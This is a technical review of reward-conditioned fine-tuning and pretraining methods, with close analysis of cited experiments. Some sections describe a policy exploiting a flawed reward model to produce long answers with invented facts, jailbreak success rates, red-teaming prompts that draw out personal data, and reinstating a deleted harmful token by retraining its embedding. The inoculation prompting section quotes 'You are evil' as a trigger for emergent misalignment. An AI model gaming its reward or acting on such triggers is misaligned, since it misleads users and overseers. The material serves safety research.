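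The training settings make even the larger gain hard to interpret. Ordinary fine-tuning made two passes over 720 expert solutions, while tagged fine-tuning made five passes over the same solutions plus 720 failures. With batches of 16, the ordinary model received 90 updates and the tagged one received 450. Five passes of ordinary fine-tuning might have closed part of the gap, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

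The second stage was also unequal, with batches of 256 for RC-GRPO and 64 for the GRPO baseline. This affects the evidence for the proposed mechanism, which is that mixed tokens keep the rewards in a group varied. Zhong and colleagues infer this from larger gaps between the highest and lowest advantage in a group. Averaged over the last 70 training steps, the gap was 3.58 with tags in both stages, 3.51 with tags only during GRPO, 3.46 with tags only in fine-tuning and 3.22 with none.

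However, with five attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, this gap can't exceed 2.5. The reported values look more like gaps across a whole batch, where the highest advantage comes from a group with one success and the lowest from a group with one failure. If the software uses the sample standard deviation, the largest possible gap is 3.58, which is the value reported for the full method. A larger batch is more likely to contain both kinds of group, so batch size alone could produce the pattern. A larger gap also didn't always come with higher accuracy. The run with tags only during GRPO had a larger gap than the run with tags only in fine-tuning, but solved 22 fewer tasks.

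In the logs of the best run, the policy's entropy, which measures how random the model's choices are, fell by about half while the reward rose. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the tokens helped by making those choices more random.

Some test tasks may also have resembled training tasks. The benchmark has four categories of 200 tasks, and tasks with the same number in different categories are related. Zhong and colleagues say they kept all versions of a numbered task on the same side of the split. If every number occurs in all four categories, the test set should contain 20 tasks from each, but it contains 18, 23, 17 and 22. Any overlap could have helped all the trained models, perhaps especially those trained on each expert solution five times.

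## Is training more stable than with PPO?

Hu and colleagues argue that their offline methods train more stably than PPO, but they didn't measure stability. The claim is hard to test as stated because training can be unstable in several ways, with different causes.

### Four meanings of stability

Training can be unstable in several ways. Results can vary from run to run, which developers measure by repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. The method can be sensitive to its settings, so that a slightly higher learning rate ruins the result. A run can collapse, with quality dropping sharply and not recovering. The model's responses can also slowly become more alike while its reward is still rising.

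The usual measure of diversity during training is the policy's entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17 nats.

| Problem | Supervised training on fixed data | Repeated training on the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
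| Spread across seeds | The seed changes the order of the examples | The seed also changes the examples themselves |
| Sensitivity to settings | Learning rate, number of passes, tag or threshold | The same, plus sampling temperature, samples per round and elite fraction |
| Sudden collapse | Bad output can't enter the training data | Bad output can enter the next round's data |
| Loss of diversity | The loss penalizes leaving out any part of the data | Answers that the model stops writing disappear from the data |

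A fixed dataset removes the feedback loop between what the model writes and what it learns from. This prevents self-reinforcing collapse, although a very high learning rate can still ruin a run. It also protects diversity, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a training response approaches zero. Too many passes over the data can still cause overfitting. Training also remains sensitive to settings, as shown by Hu and colleagues' own reward-weighted regression, which ended up worse than the model it started from.

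The loop can eliminate good answers even when every reward is correct. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each with a probability of 50 percent. An ideal model trained on a fixed dataset that contains both equally often keeps this balance however long it trains. But if the model retrains on 20 of its own responses per round and fits them exactly, the first round might contain 12 of one answer and 8 of the other, and the next round would start from 60 and 40 percent. On average, the chance that two responses differ shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/20$ per round, from 50 percent to about 24 percent after 14 rounds. Eventually the model gives only one of the two answers, and which one depends on the random seed.

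### How PPO runs collapsed

PPO trains the policy on its own samples throughout, so all four problems can arise. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, examined collapse and sensitivity to settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to be helpful and harmless, and described a failure they call pattern collapse, in which the reward rose and the training loss settled, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

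The reward model made mistakes that a policy could exploit. In its worst disagreements with human raters, it gave high scores to long answers with invented facts and low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.

Because the reward and the loss looked healthy in failed runs, the researchers compared good and bad runs to find better warning signs. In collapsed runs, the responses grew longer and their perplexity fell. The KL divergence from the reference model also changed markedly. The researchers then tested possible remedies:

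| Change to PPO | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Little difference |
| Normalizing rewards and capping extreme values | More stable, but the warning signs still grew over time |
| Normalizing and capping advantages | Similar to capping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty at every token, with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
| Extra reward for high entropy | Also stable, but only with the right settings and code |
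| Training the critic before the policy | A steadier start |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Training failed |

Some caps were strict. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, a response three standard deviations above the average counts no more than one 0.3 above it. Looser caps led to higher rewards, but the researchers warn that the higher rewards didn't mean better responses.

Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, combines normalized and capped rewards with the KL penalty and a pre-trained critic. It also limits the size of each gradient and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred PPO-max's responses in 62 percent of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5 percent. On helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. The researchers acknowledge that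 they aimed more for stability than for the best final performance.

It is unclear how well the recipe carries over to other systems. In an earlier Anthropic experiment with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the KL penalty made no significant difference, whereas Zheng and colleagues found it critical. The reward model also matters. It was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO runs that used the 200-step version went badly.

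Reward tags, like PPO, depend on a reward model's scores, so a flawed reward model will mislabel some of the training responses. But if the dataset is fixed, the policy can't add new examples of the mistake to it, whereas with PPO the policy generates more of whatever the reward model overrates and trains on those responses.

### Errors in the code

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. OpenAI had tuned the settings for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO separately. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for all three stages and all three model sizes, and trained with four seeds. Larger models wrote better summaries, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that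 OpenAI had released.

PPO therefore doesn't always need an extensive search for settings, at least for short summaries. But developers do have to get its implementation details right, and the paper lists more than 20 of them. One concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. With different parts switched off, the same weights might later give it a probability of 0.125. PPO would then compute a ratio of 1.25, which is outside its clipping range, although the policy hasn't changed. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient. The KL penalty would also be off by $\beta \times 0.22$. Huang and colleagues therefore switch dropout off. A supervised loss has no such ratio and works with dropout.

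Other errors affect supervised methods just as much. Training software pads short texts with extra tokens and leaves those tokens out of the loss. If it uses the end-of-text token as padding, the model never learns to end a response and often keeps writing. Conditional alignment would have the same problem.

Many of the remedies are now part of standard software. In OpenRLHF, Hu and colleagues normalize rewards and advantages, and freeze the policy's weights at the start so that the critic can train first.

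### PPO and GRPO in recent practice

PPO remained in wide use despite these problems. In July 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* still called it the predominant method for learning from human feedback. For reasoning tasks, many developers turned to GRPO after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as the default in many open-source projects, often chosen without a stated reason. In 2026, de Vries and colleagues also described a shift toward methods without a critic.

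GRPO has no critic to train, and a program that checks final answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. Both should make training more stable. The popularity of these methods shows that teams can get policy gradients to work on language models, but not how many runs they have to restart or how much tuning each run takes.

### Does training on correct answers alone hold up?

Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT against PPO and GRPO on math problems. In each iteration, the model generated four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the answers. RAFT then fine-tuned the model only on the correct solutions.

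The researchers also tested a variant, RAFT++, that borrows PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Like PPO, RAFT takes several gradient steps on each batch. RAFT++ accounts for the resulting change in the policy by maximizing, for each token of a correct solution,

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

In the comparison, Reinforce is a basic policy-gradient method without a critic or a baseline. Correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get −1. The scores are average percent accuracies on three math benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

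| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT came close to PPO, and RAFT++ came close to GRPO. The researchers tuned every method for its best performance, so the table doesn't show which was easiest to tune. The paper also doesn't report the spread across seeds.

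The benefit of RAFT++ depended on clipping. With the ratio but without the clip, the method did worse than plain RAFT. A likely reason is that the gradient of the ratio is

$$\nabla \rho_t = \rho_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Without clipping, PPO would push a token's probability up twice as strongly once that probability had doubled. Clipping removes the push when the ratio of new to old probability reaches the upper limit. Plain RAFT keeps the weight on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ at 1, so it has no such amplification to control.

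On both models, entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO, which the final scores don't show. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its progress slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues explain that a policy with low entropy tries fewer different ways to solve a problem and so finds fewer new solutions. They attribute GRPO's higher entropy to its training on wrong solutions as well as correct ones. Quark's elite-only version also lost diversity, though its reward came from a toxicity classifier.

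In a further run with Llama, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8. Entropy stayed more stable than with the original limits, and the model earned a higher reward late in training. The change mainly helps rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 before clipping takes effect, instead of 0.012. For a token at 0.9, neither upper limit matters, because its probability can't exceed 1.

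The paper also examines why Reinforce did worse than GRPO. If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without any example of what to write instead. Removing such problems from each batch raised the training reward substantially, while removing problems with only correct solutions made little difference. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main benefit is that it ignores problems with only wrong solutions, since every advantage in such a group is zero. But subtracting the group's average reward also makes these advantages zero, and making only that change to Reinforce didn't raise the reward, so ignoring these problems can't be the whole explanation.

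### Follow the Winners

De Vries and colleagues try to make the cross-entropy method more stable by selecting less sharply. They designed their method, Follow the Winners, for agents that act in live software systems. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting state, but a team may be unable to reset a live service or recreate a security incident. Follow the Winners therefore makes one attempt per task and compares attempts across tasks.

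The policy's attempts go into a replay buffer, which holds a fixed number of attempts and drops the oldest to make room for new ones. For each update, the system draws many small batches of $C$ attempts at random from the buffer and keeps the best $K$ in each. It fine-tunes the model on the selected attempts with the supervised loss and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

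If the buffer holds $N$ attempts and $r = 1$ is the best, the chance that a given winner is the attempt with rank $r$ is

$$\Pr(r) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \frac{\binom{N-r}{C-1-j}\,\binom{r-1}{j}}{\binom{N}{C}}$$

Each term of the sum is the chance that a batch contains this attempt, $j$ better ones and $C-1-j$ worse ones. The next table shows how often selection picks an attempt, relative to random picking, for a large buffer and batches of five. The last column shows the classical method with an elite fraction of 0.2.

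| Attempt | Keep 1 of 5 | Keep 2 of 5 | Keep 3 of 5 | Keep the top fifth of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the buffer | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Better than 90% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Better than 70% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Better than 50% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Better than 20% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0 |

Keeping fewer winners or drawing larger batches makes selection stricter. If one batch contains the whole buffer, the method selects exactly as the classical cross-entropy method does. An attempt's weight never exceeds $C/K$, however high its reward, so a single lucky outlier can't dominate an update.

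The buffer also stabilizes training by mixing the current policy's attempts with those of earlier versions, so one bad update changes only part of the training data. The KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves toward the selected attempts. Its coefficient was only 0.001 in the language-model experiments, so selection and the buffer probably did more than the penalty to keep training stable.

When attempts at different tasks are compared with each other, most of the winners come from easy tasks, as they do under a common reward threshold. The stability analysis doesn't address this drawback.

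### Why selection can favor erratic answers

Some rewards are partly random. An agent may take the same actions twice and succeed only once because the system it works with behaved differently. Selecting by rank can then favor the wrong behavior.

Suppose the system compares five attempts and keeps the best one, and the rewards of four of them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the fifth attempt always earns 0.5, it is kept 23 percent of the time. If its reward instead varies, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, it is kept 31 percent of the time. The model would learn to prefer the erratic attempt, although its average reward is lower.

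De Vries and colleagues measure this effect with a risk offset, the difference between the reward that selection implicitly credits to an attempt and its true average $\mu$. For normally distributed rewards, the offset is approximately

$$(\mu - t)\left( \frac{\sigma_0 s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2 s^2}} - 1 \right), \qquad t = \mu_0 + \sigma_0 a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the attempt's own noise, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the buffer. The reward that an attempt has to beat is random because it depends on the other attempts in the batch. Its average is $t$, and on a standard normal scale its mean and standard deviation are $a$ and $s$. In the example, $a$ is 1.03 and $s$ is 0.70, so the erratic attempt gets an offset of 0.69, and selection treats it like a reliable attempt that earns 0.69.

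The credited reward approaches $t$ as the noise grows, so even extreme noise can't raise a poor attempt's credit above the threshold. Noise lowers the credit of an attempt whose true average is above $t$. Keeping more winners lowers the threshold, which reduces the extra credit that erratic attempts get. GRPO has no such offset in this analysis, because its advantage changes in direct proportion to the reward and the noise averages out.

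The researchers tested these predictions on bandits, simple problems in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with random rewards. One option had an average reward of 10 with little noise, and the other had an average reward of 0 with noise that they gradually increased. GRPO kept choosing the better option only if they lowered its learning rate as the noise grew. Follow the Winners and DPO eventually chose between the two at random. In another test, where rare rewards were enormous, GRPO became unstable while the two rank-based methods did not.

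GRPO is more stable than Follow the Winners when ties are common. When nearly every attempt succeeds, a comparison usually ends in a tie, and Follow the Winners picks one attempt at random and trains on it. GRPO makes no update in that case because its advantages are zero. The researchers tested this with two options, the better of which succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, and repeated each run with 100 seeds. GRPO's learning was noticeably more stable. With a small buffer, Follow the Winners learned noisily because of its chance selections. With a buffer that never discarded anything, its policy kept imitating early attempts and hardly improved unless the gap between the options was large. With continuous rewards, where ties are rare, Follow the Winners found the better option with every buffer that discarded old attempts, while GRPO seemed to stall when the gap was small.

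### Results on Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. De Vries and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images as well as text, on a small version with a six-by-six grid and one box. They ran each method with five seeds and tested it on 128 puzzles. Follow the Winners used a buffer of 2,000 attempts and batches of five.

With one or two winners per batch, Follow the Winners learned about as fast as PPO and GRPO and reached similar success rates, though the paper shows these only as curves. REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method, learned more slowly and varied much more across seeds. Like Follow the Winners, it makes one attempt per task and has no critic, but it compares each reward with the batch average and has no replay buffer. The result suggests that a method without a critic or repeated attempts needs some other way to reduce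 noise. It doesn't show that Follow the Winners is more stable than PPO or GRPO, whose curves were similar.

With three winners per batch, the success rate rose to about 40 percent and then collapsed to zero. An attempt at a puzzle mostly either succeeds or fails, so a batch with fewer than three successes has to fill its remaining places with failures, which the model then imitates. Treating the results as purely successes and failures, we can calculate the share of winners that are real successes:

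| Success rate in the buffer | Keep 1 of 5 | Keep 2 of 5 | Keep 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 79% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| 10% | 41% | 25% | 17% |

Even with three winners per batch, the selected attempts succeed more often than the buffer as a whole. An ideal model would therefore keep improving, so the failures among the selected attempts can't explain the collapse on their own. De Vries and colleagues attribute it to the limited number of samples and expect larger batches and buffers to reduce it, though this would slow learning. Errors in fine-tuning may also have outweighed the gains from selection. Accepting only successes, as ReST-EM does, would at least keep the failures out of the training data.

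The collapse shows that a method that trains on its own samples can be unstable even with a supervised loss. Changing one setting from two to three made a run that had matched PPO fail completely.

### Results on Search-R1

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-3B answered factual questions using a tool that searches Wikipedia. The setup came from Search-R1, an earlier project that had trained the same model with PPO and GRPO. Follow the Winners used a buffer of 10,000 attempts and kept one of every four. The test set had 51,713 questions.

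| Method | Correct answers | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, published result | 32.5% | not given |
| GRPO, published result | 33.6% | not given |
| Follow the Winners | 35.46%, standard deviation 0.15 | 3 |

Follow the Winners is ahead by about two points, but de Vries and colleagues did not rerun PPO or GRPO. They used different training software and their own version of the search tool, which could explain the gap. They claim only that their method matches the published results.

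The small standard deviation is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.08 to 0.94 points. With five runs, as on Sokoban, the true value could still be almost three times the estimate. More runs would be expensive, since all the experiments in the paper used about 6,000 GPU hours and cost an estimated $25,000 to $35,000.

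De Vries and colleagues are also testing a method they invented, and they had not released their code when the paper appeared. In their favor, they took most settings from earlier work on the two tasks instead of tuning them for their own method.

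## What is gained by keeping low-reward examples?

Tagging, unlike filtering, also trains on low-reward responses. These may help a model with limited data and capacity, though they would add nothing for an ideal one. The drawback is that a model trained on what follows the low tag can produce low-reward responses.

### Three possible gains

The simplest gain is more training data. A rude comment, for example, is still mostly ordinary English and may contain useful facts. The model uses the same weights for every tag, so what it learns from low-reward text can also help it write under the high-reward tag. This should help more in pretraining, when the model is still learning the language, than in fine-tuning.

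The second gain is the contrast between good and bad answers. Suppose that both tend to open with a greeting, but only the good ones give reasons. A model trained on good answers alone learns both habits, and its data don't show which one led to the reward. When the model trains on all the answers with reward tags, it learns that a greeting is equally likely under either tag, while reasons are more likely under the high-reward tag. A developer can amplify this difference through guidance.

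The third is recognition. By Bayes' rule, a tagged model can estimate whether a response is bad:

$$P(\text{low} \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{low})\, p(\text{low} \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, \text{low})\, p(\text{low} \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x, \text{high})\, p(\text{high} \mid x)}$$

If both tags are equally common and a response has a probability of 0.0004 under the low tag and 0.0001 under the high one, there is an 80 percent chance that it is bad. The model must be able to write bad text to recognize it this way, because the calculation uses the text's probability under the low tag.

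The fine-tuning experiments with Quark and RC-GRPO did not isolate these gains. The larger comparisons come from pretraining.

### Tags against filtering in 2023

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained from scratch with different losses. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three goals were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to follow the standard style guide for Python code. An automatic tool scored every sentence or line of code.

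For conditional training, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line, which worked much better than using one token per document. They left 1 percent of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they included the tags in the loss, so the model also learned to generate them. When generating text, they started with the good token and blocked the model from producing the bad one.

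The alternatives to conditional training, which tags text by reward, were filtering, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression, and unlikelihood training on the low-reward text. The average toxicity score of the model's own text was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Conditional training gave the lowest toxicity score of these methods, but filtering did best on code style.

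To measure general ability, the researchers compared each model's predictions with those of a much larger OpenAI model. On personal information and code, filtering moved the model furthest from this reference. They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Pretraining method | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
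|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Tags and filtering differed by only about a point here, close to the spread between repeated fine-tuning runs. On programming problems, filtering was the only feedback-based method that matched standard training when the model had 100 attempts per problem. Keeping low-reward text therefore had no consistent advantage for general ability.

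The comparison also puts filtering at a disadvantage. Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by their average score, but tagged individual sentences. If five of a document's fifty sentences are toxic, the filter keeps or discards all fifty, while the tags mark only the five. The filtered model also had to be trained on its remaining documents several times to reach the same number of training tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering tokens with filtering documents as ways to remove medical knowledge from models. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, and reduced other abilities less. Tags might have had a smaller advantage over a filter that removed individual sentences.

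Korbak and colleagues also found that tags worked better when training used them from the start. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. Google later used control tokens on a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues describe the results on toxicity as good.

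### A tag that the model learns to predict

The best-known successor is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens. It uses a single tag that means "potentially unsafe content". The researchers insert the tag at about one in twenty positions, chosen at random, within a harmful passage rather than before it, and never insert it in safe text.

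This position changes what the model learns. A tag before a text tells the model what to write next, whereas a tag inside the text is something to predict from what has come so far. An ideal model gives it a probability of about

$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The model gives the tag a probability of about 0.04 when the text so far is 80 percent likely to be harmful, and 0.005 when it is 10 percent likely. The model has learned to detect harmful text, so no separate classifier is needed when it is used.

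Safe Beam Search relies on this detector. Ordinary beam search generates several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At every token, the safe version first discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability. In training, a harmful passage has only about an 8 percent chance of running for 50 tokens without a tag, so an ideal model would predict a lower tag probability the longer a text ran without one. A fixed cutoff would therefore miss more harmful text as length increased. Ranking avoids this problem because it compares candidates of the same length, which are all affected in the same way.

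Maini and colleagues combined the tag with several changes to the data. A language model rewrote harmful web pages so that they explained the risks, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Another dataset presented moral lessons as educational articles. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it again on math problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

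| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| Full system, with tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the best results without tags came from replacing harmful text with something better rather than removing it. The drop from 20.0 to 8.4 percent is the closest there is to a measurement of the tag's effect, and it probably includes the effect of Safe Beam Search. To compare tagging with filtering, the ablations would need a model trained on raw web text with tags as the only change, and they don't include one.

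When Maini and colleagues added the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with about 8 percent when they included it in pretraining. This matters for conditional alignment, which also adds its tags after pretraining. However, the 8 percent figure matches the result for the full system, which also used rewritten data and refusals, while the other model had standard pretraining. Those additions may account for much of the gap.

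In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of training and added the other data after that. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With Safe Beam Search, the model that had the tags from the start was the safest, and its internal activations also separated safe from harmful text most clearly. But Safe Beam Search resisted prompts with automatically optimized attack strings better in the models that started with safe text alone and were given the tags later.

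Sam and colleagues' results also bear on the value of more data. The model trained with all the interventions from the start answered 12.7 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0 percent for the model trained only on safe text. The two models' averages over seven benchmarks were closer, at 37.2 and 36.1 percent. The extra material was largely rewritten text, so the difference doesn't show that raw harmful text would have helped.

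### Recognition without a tag, or without imitation

A model can learn to recognize toxic text without any labels. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. The more posts they added, the better the models detected toxicity, and the more toxic text they generated. The researchers then found directions in the activations that separate toxic from harmless text, and steered the models by shifting the activations away from toxicity. Up to a point, the steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers report that this approach balanced low toxicity and general ability better than two methods that annotate pretraining sentences with their toxicity. The benefit of bad examples therefore doesn't depend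 on tags, but a developer still needs some way to steer the model.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that control tokens teach a model to produce harmful text and only then suppress it. Their alternative keeps harmful tokens in the text but removes them from the loss. If $l_i$ is 1 for a harmful token and 0 otherwise, the loss is

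$$L = -\sum_i (1 - l_i) \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Suppose a story contains an insult, followed by another character's reaction. The model is not trained to predict the insult, but it has to use the insult to predict the reaction.

The researchers continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from toxic Reddit documents. They measured how well the model recognized toxicity by training a simple classifier on its activations. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved recognition but made the model's own text more toxic. When the researchers left the harmful tokens out of the loss, recognition improved further and toxicity did not rise. Training only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from reading toxic text and not just from reading Reddit. This is good evidence that recognition doesn't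 require imitation, at least for toxicity in a small model. The experiment did not test control tokens, so it doesn't measure how much worse tagging would have been.

Whether a developer should keep bad text depends on the kind of harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats and found that the models stayed ignorant of the subject even when attackers tampered with them. Filtering did not protect as well against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, probably because knowledge of pathogens comes from relatively few specialized texts, while a model can form an insult from ordinary words. Rathi and Radford add that a model can learn to respond appropriately to questions about a subject even after they filtered out content on it.

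### Does the label contain the behavior?

Korbak and colleagues tested their models with prompts that another language model, InstructGPT, wrote to draw out bad text. The test ran for ten rounds, with successful earlier prompts given to InstructGPT as examples. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's average score was up to ten times lower than the standard model's. But all the models' scores kept rising through the tenth round and showed no sign of leveling off.

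The most successful single attacks look less favorable to tags:

| Goal | Standard pretraining | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information, items per character | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style, violations per character | 0.41 | 0.71 |

For code, the score included the prompt itself, so a prompt full of violations scored badly whatever the model added. The result for personal information is harder to dismiss, although the best result of a search is partly due to luck. The winning prompt was a list of five email addresses. In training, the good token never came before a sentence where the detector had found an address, so the model had no examples of how to continue such a list under that token. The list is also strong evidence that another address will follow, and evidence from the rest of the text can outweigh the tag.

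Korbak and colleagues also restricted these attackers by always supplying the good token and blocking the bad one, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker asks for the low-reward text directly. A company that runs its own model can enforce this restriction, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove it.

For this reason, Lu and colleagues propose deleting the low-reward tokens before releasing a Quark model. The model represents each reward token as a row of numbers in its embedding table, with 1,280 numbers per row in GPT-2 Large. With five reward groups, deleting all but the top token would remove 5,120 of the model's roughly 0.8 billion numbers. Users could then no longer request the toxic groups by their tokens. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this "doesn't fully mitigate undesirable behavior", but they expect bad outputs to become less frequent because the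 tokens correlate strongly with the rewards.

The deletion leaves the other weights that learned to respond to the tokens. Someone with the weights could add a new token, freeze the rest of the model, and train only the new token's embedding row on toxic examples. Fitting those 1,280 numbers is far easier than teaching the model the behavior from scratch. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *pretraining language models with human preferences* suggests the stronger measure of blocking the whole direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the bad token. This might also stop other inputs from having the same effect as the token, but someone with the weights could undo it too.

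Deletion also works only if the token has no other use. Hu and colleagues wrote their rewards as ordinary numbers, and a developer can't remove the digits and the minus sign from a language model. The same applies to SteerLM's "toxicity:9" and to tags made of words.

### Inoculation prompting

A tag written in words can also test whether a behavior stays confined to prompts that include the tag. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples with an unwanted trait and add an instruction that asks for the trait. They leave the instruction out when they use the model, which should then behave normally if the trait is confined to prompts with the instruction.

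*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes tests on models trained to write insecure code. Without precautions, such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. The misbehavior was then very rare when the models were used with no instruction or with one asking for a helpful and honest assistant.

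The behavior had not disappeared, however. The instruction "You are evil" brought it back easily, as expected of a label that works. More worryingly, "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code", the opposite of what the model had learned, also brought it back to some degree. The model had linked the behavior to a wider set of prompts than the one in training, so a harmless request could trigger it by accident.

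In another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues examined which instructions work best. They measured how strongly each instruction drew out the bad behavior before training, and how well training with it kept that behavior from appearing when the instruction was absent. The correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. A plausible explanation is that a stronger instruction lowers the initial loss, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a bad response from 0.001 to 0.5 before training, the loss on that response falls from 6.9 to 0.69. A new reward token has no meaning at first, so it doesn't lower the loss this way, and the model has to learn its meaning from the contrast between good and bad examples.

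Finding a strong instruction can be hard. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted trait, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings before choosing one that told the model to play a villainous advisor.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of prompts that trigger the unwanted behavior. It adds the inoculation instruction only to examples that show the behavior. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behavior, or the inoculation instruction with an order not to follow it. This makes the method similar to reward tags, because good examples now have their own labels too. Some of these labels use almost the same words as the inoculation instruction, so the model has to learn more than a loose association between those words and the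 behavior.

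## When does asking for a high reward fail?

A high reward tag doesn't always lead to a good response. The requested reward may lie outside the training data, or the data may contain no good response to learn from. High rewards can also come from luck or from a mistake by the reward model, and a model given a high reward tag then imitates the responses that received them.

### Scores outside the training range

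Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, although most of their training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. They call 5.0 the better choice in a footnote, which gives no results for other values.

A numeric tag can work outside its training range if the model has learned a trend. Suppose answers scored 0 average 100 words, those scored 1 average 150, and those scored 2 average 200. The model learned in pretraining that 5.0 is more than 2.0, so it may continue the trend and write longer answers when the tag is 5.0.

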